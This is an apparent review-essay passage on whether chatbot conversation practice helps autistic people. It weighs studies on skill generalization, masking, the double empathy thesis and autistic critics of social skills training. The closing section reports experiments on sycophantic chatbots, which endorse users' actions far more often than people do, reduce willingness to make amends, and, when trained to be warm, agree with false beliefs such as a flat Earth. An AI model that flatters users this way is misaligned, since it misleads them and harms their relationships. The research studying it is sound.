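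"Eight of nine" is a generous count, because a trial qualified if one skill improved in one new setting. In one trial, children made several gains with their teacher, including in shared attention and language, but only the gains in play appeared with a researcher. In another, children directed their teacher's attention to things more often but did not spend more time jointly engaged with the teacher. With their mothers, they spent more time jointly engaged but did not direct attention more often. The reviewers counted this as generalization because the two skills overlap. The one trial with no significant carry-over was also the largest, with 152 children. A later analysis of that trial found that children who started more exchanges with their parents tended to do better with a researcher, so there may have been some carry-over that was too small to show up when the groups were compared.

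Carruthers, Charman and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisation of Social Communication Skills by Autistic Children During Play-Based Assessments*, followed 248 autistic children aged 2 to 11 for a year. They filmed each child playing with a parent at home, a teaching assistant at school and an unfamiliar researcher at a university. Raters scored the videos without knowing when in the year they were filmed. Children who communicated better with a parent after seven months communicated better with the researcher after twelve, even after accounting for their earlier scores. A difference of one standard deviation with a parent was associated with a difference of roughly 0.65 standard deviations with the researcher. Progress at home also predicted progress at school. However, progress at school did not predict progress with the researcher once the analysis accounted for progress at home, perhaps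 because 63 percent of the children had changed teaching assistants at least once.

The link was about equally strong regardless of the child's age, nonverbal ability or level of repetitive behaviour. But these results describe how the children developed and do not show that training made skills carry over. The children, most of whom had limited language, came from a trial of parent and teacher coaching that had produced no overall benefit on this measure. Their progress makes it hard to argue that autistic children cannot generalize social skills, but it is weak evidence on whether an adult who practises small talk by text will manage it in person.

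### What is known about adults

The evidence is much thinner for adults. Howlin (2021) concludes in *Adults with Autism* that even trials with positive results offer little evidence that skills carry over to ordinary community settings. One review that Howlin cites found only 11 randomized trials on adults' social functioning between 1980 and 2017, and rated just one as strong. Most participants in this research are in their teens or twenties and have no intellectual disability.

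*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Social Skills Training for Adults* (2021) is more positive. It pooled five randomized trials with 145 participants and found large improvements in social responsiveness, but parents supplied the ratings. According to Płatos and colleagues, adults in the earlier PEERS trials also became more socially active than people on a waiting list. A later Korean trial of the same program found immediate gains only in knowledge. In another trial, training did no better than a group that only gave autistic adults a chance to socialize. If that result is replicated, some of the benefit of social skills groups may come from being with other people, which a chatbot cannot provide in the same form.

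Work and wellbeing each need their own measures. *Mental health in autistic adults*, a review of reviews, argues that better interview skills do not amount to employment or a better quality of life. Howlin adds that more work and more social contact sometimes come with poorer mental health, so a person can improve on one outcome and get worse on another. The programs with a better record on employment do more than train the autistic person. In supported employment, staff help someone find and keep a job and also advise managers and colleagues. Howlin reports that it leads to better pay and quality of life than alternatives such as sheltered workshops.

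### Is there an autistic generalization deficit?

Textbooks and papers often state that autistic people have particular difficulty generalizing skills to new settings. The claim dates from behavioural therapy in the 1970s, and some researchers still defend it. Howlin describes an argument by the psychologist Peter Vermeulen, who considers "context blindness" a characteristic of autism. If autistic people have trouble using context to decide how to act, skills learned in a clinic will always be of limited use outside it. The same would apply to skills learned from a chatbot.

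Claims that autistic people struggle to use skills outside the setting where they learned them are more common than tests of those claims. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Management Interventions in Teaching Daily Living Skills* repeats the claim, but only five of its 15 studies measured whether skills carried over, and in those five they carried over very well. Reviews of other small studies that tracked individual learners also found that, on average, people used a trained skill about as often in new settings as in the original one, though results varied widely. Laboratory experiments on sorting dot patterns or naming pictures have given mixed results. Most tested people within minutes, on material very similar to what they had just learned, which is very different from using a skill in daily life.

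Poor test design could make a deficit appear where none exists. Carruthers and colleagues found that 24 of the 38 trials they examined either did not check whether children had learned the target skill or found that they had not. When such a trial reports no improvement at school, the teaching may be at fault. Broad questionnaires add to the problem because they cover dozens of behaviours that nobody taught.

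The training trials don't show whether autistic people have more trouble generalizing social skills than other people do. Children with ADHD also generalize inconsistently after social training, and non-autistic adults forget much of what they practise on courses. To test for a difficulty specific to autism, researchers would have to teach autistic and non-autistic people the same conversational skill until both groups could do it equally well, then test them somewhere new. The experiments with tilted lines described earlier are closer to this design than any of the training trials, but researchers disagree about what those experiments showed. On present evidence, some autistic people generalize some social skills, and nobody knows whether they do so less than others. This evidence is too weak to justify either dismissing chatbot practice in advance or assuming that a good score in an app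 will lead to a good conversation.

### Building carry-over into practice

In 1977, the psychologists Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer argued that trainers should plan for generalization instead of hoping it will follow. They described nine approaches, three of which are especially relevant to a practice partner that always approves.

Trainers can use many examples so that the learner picks up what the examples have in common. A chatbot seems well suited to this because it can play a shy coworker, a brusque one and a manager in a single evening, but their reactions have to vary too. If all three gladly accept the learner's invitation, the learner has practised handling only one reaction. A 2018 study that Herlitasari and colleagues describe included varied difficulties in simulated office and shop work with three autistic adults. Supervisors deliberately gave vague instructions, withheld materials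 or criticized the work, and the participants got much better at asking for help, apologizing and responding to feedback.

Loose training means varying incidental details between attempts so that the skill does not become tied to any of them. Typed practice with a chatbot varies little, because the chatbot always waits as long as the user likes and never interrupts or mishears. Users can add some variation themselves, for instance by speaking aloud or practising in a busy place. They have less control over the chatbot's approval, which may matter most because learners watch for the other person's reaction.

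Natural consequences are the rewards that ordinary life provides. A child who learns to show a toy to a parent gets attention for it, and will probably get attention from other adults too, so the habit can continue without a therapist. The natural reward for a lunch invitation is having lunch together. A chatbot's praise is an extra reward that the woman won't get at the office. A useful skill can still carry over, because coworkers who like her invitation will keep the habit going whether or not the chatbot praised it. If only the chatbot responded well to the invitation, the habit will get no such support.

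The evidence that these methods work is weaker than their long use might suggest. All nine trials of young children used at least one of them, so there was no group without them for comparison. In *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder*, researchers included parents and teachers in the training to help skills carry over to home and school. Parents saw no additional carry-over. Teachers reported more cooperation and self-control, but they had taken part in the training themselves. Afsharnejad and colleagues found that neither the teaching strategy nor the setting reliably changed the results of group programs.

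## Autistic critics of social skills training, and the evidence for and against them

A practised skill can carry over to the office and still be the wrong thing to teach. If practice with a chatbot led the woman with the lunch invitation to open with small talk, hold her coworker's gaze and hide her nervousness, many autistic critics of social skills training would call that a harm, even though it would count as a success in a trial.

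Autistic critics argue that social skills training makes autistic people adapt even though the misunderstanding between them and non-autistic people is mutual. They also argue that training teaches masking, which damages people, and that researchers measure success by non-autistic manners and seldom look for harm. These claims are separate, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

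### Is the misunderstanding mutual?

Milton, who is autistic, named the double empathy problem in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). In a later passage quoted in *The social self* (2026), Milton writes that mutual understanding can break down between any two people, but that this is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

The traditional view of autism, that autistic people simply communicate less well, predicts that two autistic people will have more trouble communicating than any other pair. This thesis attributes the trouble to a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, so it predicts that two autistic people will do about as well as two non-autistic people, and that mixed pairs will do worse than either.

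In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested these predictions with a version of the game of telephone. They formed nine chains of eight adults. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person a surreal story about a bear, containing 30 details. That person retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on.

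On average, people in the autistic chains passed on 13.0 details, compared with 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. Participants in mixed chains also reported less rapport, though the difference was clearer when compared with the non-autistic chains than with the autistic ones. The double empathy thesis predicts this pattern.

However, the experiment was small, and its main analysis treated the 72 participants as independent, even though the details each person could pass on depended on what they had been told. There were really only three chains of each kind to compare.

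Most of the mixed chains' disadvantage also arose at the first retelling. In Crompton and colleagues' regression, the first person passed on about 20 details in a non-autistic chain and 14.5 in a mixed one. After that, the mixed chains lost details more slowly, at about 1.6 per person compared with 2.2 in the non-autistic chains, although Crompton and colleagues describe the mixed chains as losing details faster. When they measured each score as a share of what the first person had passed on, the mixed chains still did worst (52 percent, against 59 and 64 for the other chains), so the first retelling may not explain the whole disadvantage.

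The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic. These three people may have simplified the story because they knew their listener was autistic, as the researchers suggest, or they may have had worse memories. If non-autistic people do simplify, autistic workers may be getting less information than their colleagues, and conversation practice would not fix that.

### The larger experiment

The same group ran a much larger version with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, mostly in chains of six (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*). The journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they could not choose their main analysis to suit the results. They used a new story and a factual passage, and told about two-thirds of the participants whether others in their chain were autistic.

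This time the mixed chains passed on as much as the others. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. An explanation that ignored the type of chain did about 8 times better for the story and 125 times better for the factual passage, which is evidence against a difference and not just a failure to find one. The only difference between chains was that all-autistic chains lost details from the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones (*p* = 0.042). Nobody had predicted this, and it could easily be chance.

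The rapport ratings did not follow the predicted pattern either. On a scale of 0 to 500, people who told the story rated rapport about 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed chains, and about 33 points higher than in autistic chains. In their discussion, Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other, but their results show a negligible difference between the autistic and mixed chains. Telling people about the diagnoses seemed to raise rapport a little, by 18 to 20 points.

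The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025), described communication by autistic and non-autistic people as "just as successful". That fairly describes how much information they passed on. But the double empathy thesis predicted that communication would be worse in chains that mixed the two groups, and the study did not find this.

*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found no breakdown when participants showed each other how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. Its participants match those in the retelling study so closely in number and age that they appear to be the same people. The study therefore extends the result to a second task but is not an independent replication.

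The 2025 result may differ from the earlier one for several reasons. The newer sample was more varied, so differences of age, gender or background may have obscured the effect of autism. Retelling a passage is also much more one-sided than ordinary conversation. Or the autistic participants, who were younger than those in 2020, may have kept the mixed chains going by working hard to fit in, to their own detriment. The researchers raise this last possibility but did not measure masking.

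### Rapport, eye contact and timing

Other research suggests that mixed groups are less comfortable, at least for autistic people. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) had 143 adults build towers in small groups for five minutes. The all-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendly than the mixed groups did. Autistic participants reported less rapport with non-autistic people, while non-autistic participants reported similar rapport with autistic and non-autistic people. A non-autistic coworker may therefore feel that a chat went well without knowing that the autistic person found it a strain.

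*Communication in Autistic Adults* (2025) describes a finding that higher rapport goes with more eye contact and more small signals of listening, such as "mm-hm", in non-autistic pairs, but with less of both in autistic pairs. A coach that teaches everyone to make eye contact and nod along prepares them for conversations with non-autistic people, but the same habits might make conversations with other autistic people worse.

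Studies of timing are harder to interpret. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* (2026) reports that autistic pairs more often switched speakers without a pause. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* (2026) reports longer pauses in autistic pairs. Both papers treat their results as compatible with the double empathy thesis. If both results fit the thesis, it predicts very little about timing.

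Livingston and colleagues (2024) raise a similar general objection in *The double empathy problem*, arguing that the idea is poorly defined and easily confused with others. In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they add that many experiments on double empathy do not measure empathy at all. The telephone experiments, for example, measured memory, retelling and rapport. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* disputes Livingston and colleagues' warning that applying the idea could harm autistic people.

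Some supporters have revised the thesis instead. *All the workplace is a stage* (2026) acknowledges the criticism that conversations between autistic people have not proved reliably smoother, and suggests that non-autistic norms make those conversations harder too. Perhaps they do, but the revised thesis is hard to test because it can explain smooth and awkward conversations equally well.

The telephone experiments are evidence against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at getting information across, at least among the fluent speakers with above-average IQs who took part. They don't show that training is pointless. Someone who moves abroad may want to learn the local language even though there is nothing wrong with her own, and an autistic person with mostly non-autistic colleagues may want practice for a similar reason. The case for training the colleagues doesn't depend on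 the mixed chains either, because when a supervisor gives vague instructions, the simplest remedy is for the supervisor to be clearer.

### Does masking cause harm?

Many autistic people say that masking harms them. In *Masking Is Life*, Miller, Rees and Pearson (2021) surveyed 144 autistic people, 49 people with other neurodevelopmental differences and 45 people with neither. All three groups described masking as exhausting and said it made them feel cut off from their real selves. Suppressing responses to sensations, and having suicidal thoughts because of masking, seemed more specific to the autistic respondents. These first-hand accounts deserve weight, but they came from volunteers on social media, so they can't show how common such experiences are.

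Questionnaire studies have mostly found the same. Hodge and Meltzoff (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*. Of the 24 that examined depression, 19 found that autistic people who masked more were also more depressed, with links ranging from weak to strong. Hodge and Meltzoff advise caution about interventions that encourage masking.

Most of these studies used the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with 25 statements. It has three parts:

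- Compensation covers copying other people and preparing for conversations in advance.
- Masking, in a narrower sense than the usual one, covers watching one's body language and the impression one makes.
- Assimilation covers feeling unable to be oneself in company and forcing oneself to interact.

Rehearsing a lunch invitation with a chatbot is a form of compensation, which has a weaker link with depression than assimilation does. Assimilation had the strongest link in four of the five studies that compared the parts of camouflaging, and three papers found no link between compensation and depression. *Camouflaging and autism* (2026) also points out that the compensation questions cover behaviour similar to the rehearsal and imitation that non-autistic children and teenagers use to learn social skills, so a high score may partly reflect learning.

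Assimilation has the opposite problem. People who say they have to force themselves to talk to others and feel they are always performing are already describing distress, or at least social anxiety, so we should expect their answers to correlate with anxiety and depression.

Researchers also rarely ask whether people wanted to mask or how tiring they found it. For example, *Risk markers for suicidality in autistic adults* scored masking out of 20 by adding up how many settings people masked in, how often they did it and for how much of the day. On that scale, a person who enjoys picking up a local accent could score as high as one who spends every meeting suppressing an urge to rock.

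### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Masking may make people depressed or anxious. But people may also mask because they are anxious, as some autistic teenagers have told interviewers. Or bullying and stigma may cause both the masking and the distress, in which case people who stopped masking might only get bullied more. Two recent studies tried to separate these explanations, with conflicting results.

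Lundin Remnélius, Neufeld and colleagues (2024), in *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?*, compared 70 pairs of twins, 42 of them identical. The twin who masked more tended to report a lower quality of life, even among identical twins. Because identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, genes and family life probably don't explain the whole link between masking and a poorer quality of life.

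This result fits the view that masking does harm, but unhappiness may also lead a twin to mask, or other children may have bullied only one of the two. Only 22 of the 140 participants were autistic, so the result is mostly about non-autistic people.

van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, followed 332 autistic adults in the Netherlands, who filled in the same questionnaires twice, about two years apart. People who masked more had more mental health difficulties at the beginning, as in other studies. If masking wears people down, they should have got worse. Instead, their difficulties decreased slightly, while those of people who masked less increased slightly. Anxiety and depression, analyzed separately, showed no reliable effect in either direction.

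This is weak evidence that masking helps. The effect was tiny, and people with many difficulties tend to have fewer later, although a rough correction for this did not remove the effect. Almost everyone filled in the first questionnaire before the Covid-19 pandemic and the second during it, when many people were seeing less of others, which may have been a relief to those who needed the most effort to socialise. The participants' average age was also 52, so any harm from masking may have happened decades earlier.

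One of the study's autistic advisers had gone back to hiding their autism after a few years of being open about it. The adviser said that hiding it had serious downsides, but that "every day I have to weigh what brings me more". Someone who deliberately chooses to hide their autism may fare quite differently from someone who can't stop hiding it.

### Does training teach masking?

Even if masking is harmful, training causes that harm only if it makes people mask more. *Camouflaging in an everyday social context* warns that it might, because lessons in non-autistic behaviour can imply that autistic people must meet non-autistic expectations to be accepted. Its autistic participants also found masking useful for working out what non-autistic people meant and for keeping a conversation coordinated. Of the conversation practice trials described so far, only the Danish trial STEPS set out to measure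 masking before and after training.

How a new social skill affects someone depends heavily on why they use it. *It is More Anxiousness than Role-playing* recommends that therapists find out whether a client masks from fear of rejection, to make up for a difficulty or to reach a personal goal. Noora's trial would have given the same score to two people who learned from it to say "I'm so sorry to hear that", even if one could finally express a concern she had always felt and the other was feigning concern several times a day.

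That trial may also have missed the people most at risk of harm from masking, because most of its participants were male and research generally finds more masking among autistic women. The twin study included only eight autistic women and girls and 14 autistic men and boys, but the women and girls averaged 106 on the masking questionnaire, whereas the men and boys averaged 62, about the same as non-autistic people.

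### What trials count as success

Kristen Bottema-Beutel, an education researcher, has criticized both what social skills programs teach and what researchers record about harm. In a 2018 commentary, she and her colleagues argued that research on how people actually talk contradicts some of the assumptions behind these programs, and that their designers should consider authenticity and stigma. In 2021, her team examined 150 reports on non-drug interventions, all for young autistic children. Only 11 mentioned adverse events, meaning harms that occurred during the intervention. Readers of the other 139 cannot tell whether no one was harmed or the researchers did not check.

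The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US organization run by autistic people, argued in its report *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) that an intervention should serve aims that matter to the autistic person, and that looking less autistic is not a legitimate aim. Trials cannot resolve this objection, because they can test whether a program makes people hold eye contact for longer but not whether people should do so.

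The criticism fits some of the trials described earlier better than others. It fits PEERS, which tests young adults on dating etiquette, a matter of custom. It fits VR-JIT less well. VR-JIT also teaches people to meet someone else's standard, but the standard is an employer's, and meeting it can lead to a job that many trainees want for their own reasons. The planned trial of Friendi.fi's two agents comes closest to what the critics ask for, because it will partly measure progress towards each participant's own goals.

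There is also some evidence that lessons in manners may not be why these programs work. In the Dutch trial of PEERS, teenagers in a comparison program that did not teach social skills improved about as much in the staged conversation as those in PEERS. Both groups may have improved through practice at the test, but a critic could reasonably ask what the lessons in manners added.

Asking participants about harm would help, but it would not be enough in trials this small. Even if the researchers had asked all 15 people in Noora's training group, a harm that affects 18 percent of users would have had about a 5 percent chance of affecting none of them. Exhaustion might also take longer to develop than the four weeks of training.

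### The case against Noora

Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, an essay by an autistic blogger, applies these criticisms to a chatbot. The blogger accepts that Noora raised people's scores, but asks whether their conversations felt better to them, whether the other person understood them better, and whether they became less lonely. The trial measured none of these. The researchers discuss the double empathy problem in their paper, as the blogger acknowledges, but did not build it into their definition of empathy or their tests.

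The essay also suggests that autistic people write Noora's model answers, that users choose which style to practise, and that a companion program teach non-autistic people to recognize autistic forms of empathy. The first two would be easy to try. Noora's makers had autistic people test the program, which is not the same as having them write the answers.

Some of the essay's claims go further than the evidence. It describes Noora as grading people by "neurotypical comfort", but the trial accepted even "Bummer" as a reply to bad news, which is not a demanding standard of polish. The essay also predicts that schools and employers who buy AI training for autistic people will buy this model, but it offers no evidence of such sales. Its objection to Stanford's headline about "teaching empathy" is stronger, because Noora teaches people to express sympathy in words, and someone who rarely does so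 may still feel it.

### The Canadian statement

The board of Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario), a Canadian self-advocacy organization, published a much broader objection on 22 November 2026. It opposes AI chatbots, AI toys and AI friendships because "People need people". It describes children as young as three playing with an AI character while the therapist watches on monitors in another room, and accuses therapy centres of doing this to save money. It gives no source for either claim. The board says it is the first autistic-led organization to oppose AI agents in autism therapy, and hopes others will follow.

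The board mainly objects to replacing people. It says little about making autistic people act less autistic, apart from a scornful remark about an AI that "teaches" a girl how to smile. A program can be open to one of these objections and not the other. A social skills group led by a person doesn't replace anybody, but it may teach its members to hide their autism. A companion app that accepts everything its user says doesn't pressure him to change, yet it is the kind of product the board most wants people to avoid.

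How far a chatbot replaces people depends on what the user would have done without it. A child loses time with an adult if a clinic uses a chatbot instead of a therapist, but Noora replaces nothing for an autistic adult who lives where there is no program for adults. The woman with the lunch invitation might have rehearsed with a friend, or not at all. Because she is practising so that she can have lunch with a coworker, the chatbot could lead to more human contact. It could also satisfy her enough that she never sends the invitation. The board is right to raise this possibility, but its statement gives no evidence of how often it happens.

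### Replies to the critics

The most important reply is that some autistic people want this kind of practice. Most of the autistic adults in the Yale survey wanted to get better at balanced conversation. Dolan reports that Noora is for people who have asked for help with social expectations and is not meant to cure anyone or change who they are. If critics persuaded developers to withdraw such programs, they would overrule these people in the name of autistic self-determination.

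Critics can answer that people's wishes reflect the pressure on them. *Camouflaging Autism in Pursuit of Friendship and Intimate Relationships* (2025) notes that autistic people who want friends mostly have to do the adjusting themselves. A worker who has lost two jobs for being "difficult" may ask for training because she sees no alternative. That is a good reason to reform workplaces, but she should still be able to get the training, since she has to earn a living in the meantime.

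The argument that people choose this training is weaker for children. Noora's trial accepted participants from age 11, and at that age a parent may want the training more than the child does. An adult's consent also means more if she is told beforehand that nobody has measured whether the practice increases masking.

### Who speaks for autistic people?

Both sides claim to speak for autistic people. CRAE's *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), from an autism research centre at University College London, summarizes Canfer Akbulut and Geoff Bird's analysis of more than five million tweets. They compared the contexts in which different groups used the same words. Organizations led by autistic people used words more like autistic individuals did, while other autism organizations used them more like parents of autistic children did.

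This gives some reason to take Autistics for Autistics more seriously as a voice of autistic people than a charity run by parents. But people can use words in similar ways without agreeing. CRAE also warns that Twitter may not represent the community and that the software may have misclassified some accounts. The analysis also leaves out people who cannot write tweets, some of whom depend on their parents to speak for them.

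No organization's statement can show what most autistic people think about chatbots. Ma and colleagues collected posts from many autistic people who rely on ChatGPT and some who distrust it. The volunteers in the Noora trial are no more representative, since people who dislike social skills training are unlikely to sign up for a trial of it. A survey of a broad sample of autistic adults, with separate questions about practice, companionship and therapy, would be more informative than any of these.

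### Training non-autistic people instead

If misunderstanding is mutual, a chatbot could also train the non-autistic coworker. A team at Tufts University built *NeuroBridge* for this purpose, with advice from three autistic students. A non-autistic user picks a topic and chats with an AI character who speaks directly and takes words literally. The program offers three versions of each message the user writes, and the user chooses the one the character is most likely to understand.

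In one exercise, the user wants advice on speeding up some software. "Is there a way to speed it up?" could be a yes-or-no question, so the character asks what the user means. The program then explains the two readings and suggests asking "What methods can I use?" Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and direct remarks that people may mistake for rudeness. The autistic advisers asked for the character to check what the user meant instead of guessing, because they do this themselves. The designers avoided mentioning autism in their instructions to the language model because they feared it would bring out stereotypes.

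The team tested the program with 12 non-autistic people aged 18 to 34, recruited at the university. Each spent about 90 minutes in the laboratory, completing every exercise twice and then answering questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that the program had helped them recognize differences in communication, and 5.6 to the statement that it would influence how they talked to autistic people. All agreed that autism can be seen as a social difference that others need to understand.

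These reactions to the prototype are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that it works. Participants did not rate their views beforehand, so some may already have held them, and three said they knew a lot about autistic communication before they started. The study had no comparison group, and the team did not observe anyone talking to an autistic person. Participants also tended to agree that social skills training can benefit autistic people (5.3), so the program had not convinced them that non-autistic people should do all the adapting.

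The program may also mislead its users. Most thought its portrayal of autism was accurate, although many had little knowledge to judge it by. One got the impression that the character's comprehension was "a bit below average". Five did not find the character's remarks as blunt as they were meant to be, so they were puzzled when the program offered them angry replies. People can form false expectations of autistic people from an invented autistic character, just as they can of coworkers from an invented coworker.

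Some of the non-autistic trainees also disliked being corrected. One complained that the feedback on blunt remarks took away his agency and felt like "playing to Autumn's whims" (Autumn was the character). Autistic critics have long made a very similar complaint about social skills training. He also wanted to know "exactly what part of my behavior was good", which a program that praised everything could not have told him.

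Even a much better version would reach only people willing to use it. The woman with the lunch invitation can practise this evening, but she can't make her coworker practise too.

### Correct the user or approve?

Suppose an autistic woman tells a colleague in a meeting, "That plan won't work", and that evening asks a chatbot whether this was all right. A chatbot that corrects her might suggest "I wonder if we could look at some other options". If it does this every time she is direct, she may learn to check each sentence before she speaks and to hide a way of talking that is natural to her and often useful. Many autistic people describe this kind of hiding, known as masking, as exhausting, though the evidence is not strong enough to show that it would make her ill.

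Suppose an autistic woman tells a chatbot that she was direct with a colleague. A chatbot that always approves, even of insults, would tell her she was right to be honest. That spares her the pressure to sound like somebody else. But if the colleague was hurt and has started to avoid her, she won't learn why from the chatbot, and she may be just as direct with him next week.

A chatbot can avoid the worst effects of both correction and approval by accepting an autistic user's style while questioning particular actions. This is easy when she insults someone, but much harder when she tells a colleague "That plan won't work", because the directness she may want to keep is also what hurt the colleague. Even a neutral remark that some people would take offence could sound to her like an instruction to soften everything she says. No trial has yet compared how much masking the corrections would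 cause with how many misunderstandings the approval would cause.

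## Experiments on what affirming answers do to people

Several experiments have tested how a chatbot's approval affects people in general. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects the user's judgment. The chatbots gave advice rather than playing another person, so the results are more relevant to chatbots that coach users than to those that act as rehearsal partners.

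### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues call their measure the action endorsement rate, which is the number of answers that explicitly approve of what the user did or plans to do, divided by the number that explicitly approve or disapprove. If a chatbot approves 60 times, disapproves 40 times and takes no clear position 100 times, its rate is 60 percent.

The rate counts only answers that took a clear position, typically about 885 of the 3,027 each model gave to requests for personal advice. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report only two experiments, with 1,604 participants, but describe some methods more fully. They explain that human checkers could reliably recognize explicit approval but had trouble telling implicit approval from neutrality. The models' rates were still much higher than people's when the researchers counted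 the unclear answers in other ways.

The published paper reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48 percent higher, calculated by subtracting the human rate from theirs, so the models' average would be about 87 percent.

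Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top commenter on every post had said they were, but the models said they were not in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top commenter said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

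The contrast between 51 percent and the human figure of zero is exaggerated because the researchers chose only posts that commenters had condemned. They also made the models pick one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have cleared about half the posters. This test alone therefore can't separate flattery from poor judgment. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of potentially harmful actions, again counting only clear answers. In one case, a user was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

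### Imagined and real conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person who had posted about one of four conflicts on a forum, and read an answer that either cleared or blamed them. The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded friendly or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

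In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable, and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to take the opposite view. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

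The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each outcome after an affirming answer than after a non-affirming one. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
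| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, affirming answers raised people's sense of being in the right by about 25 percent and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10 percent, compared with disapproving answers. Those percentages imply that average willingness was roughly 4.9 after disapproving answers and 4.4 after affirming ones, which is still slightly above the middle of the scale.

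The same arithmetic helps explain why the effects were smaller for real conflicts. After approval, people rated themselves a little over 5 out of 7 for being in the right in all three experiments. After disapproval, the ratings were about 3.3 and 3.6 for imagined conflicts but 4.2 for people's own. People seem to have resisted blame for things they had really done, perhaps with good reason, since no forum had judged those conflicts.

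Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a non-affirming answer, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one. This result is exploratory, but it is the closest to conversation practice in these experiments because it concerns what people would say to someone, not just how they feel.

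In another exploratory analysis, the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view, which it raised in fewer than 10 percent of its messages, according to the preprint. The researchers suggest that this narrower focus may explain why people became less willing to make amends. The narrower focus may simply reflect the instruction to justify the user. Either way, an autistic woman who asks such a chatbot about a tense exchange with a colleague would get little help working out what he was thinking.

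The harm came from endorsing the action. A friendly tone made no difference to how far the answers changed people's judgment of the conflict, and neither did the belief that an AI had written them, even though participants trusted an AI less than a person.

### The missing neutral answer

The live chat experiment compared a chatbot that always affirmed participants with one that always disapproved, so neither group received feedback that depended on what they said. Some of the difference between the groups may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral answers as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the design cannot show how people would have judged the conflict without AI.

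Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment with 1,500 people included decisions made without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. A version with a 59-point bias brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

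Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice helped because it contained useful information despite its slant. It made people slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers. An encouraging answer could still be useful to the woman whose coworker keeps giving vague excuses if it mentions that such excuses often mean no, but not if it only praises her persistence.

Ibrahim and colleagues did compare an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, using a second step to remove approving language from the neutral chatbot's answers. They found that after an affirming chat, people expected it to take more effort to make a confidant understand them. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

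This result does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because people can feel more justified without blaming someone else more. If participants took neutral answers as approval, the two groups would also look more alike than they should. Still, the result suggests that the effects of approval may differ less from those of an ordinary balanced answer than from those of disapproval.

### Warmth, accuracy and certainty

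Cheng and colleagues designed their answers so that tone could vary separately from content. A company that trains a chatbot to be warmer may change the content as well as the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the information the same, and trained five models on the results.

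The warmer models gave more wrong answers to questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, it was 11 points higher. In one illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warmer model offers sympathy and agrees.

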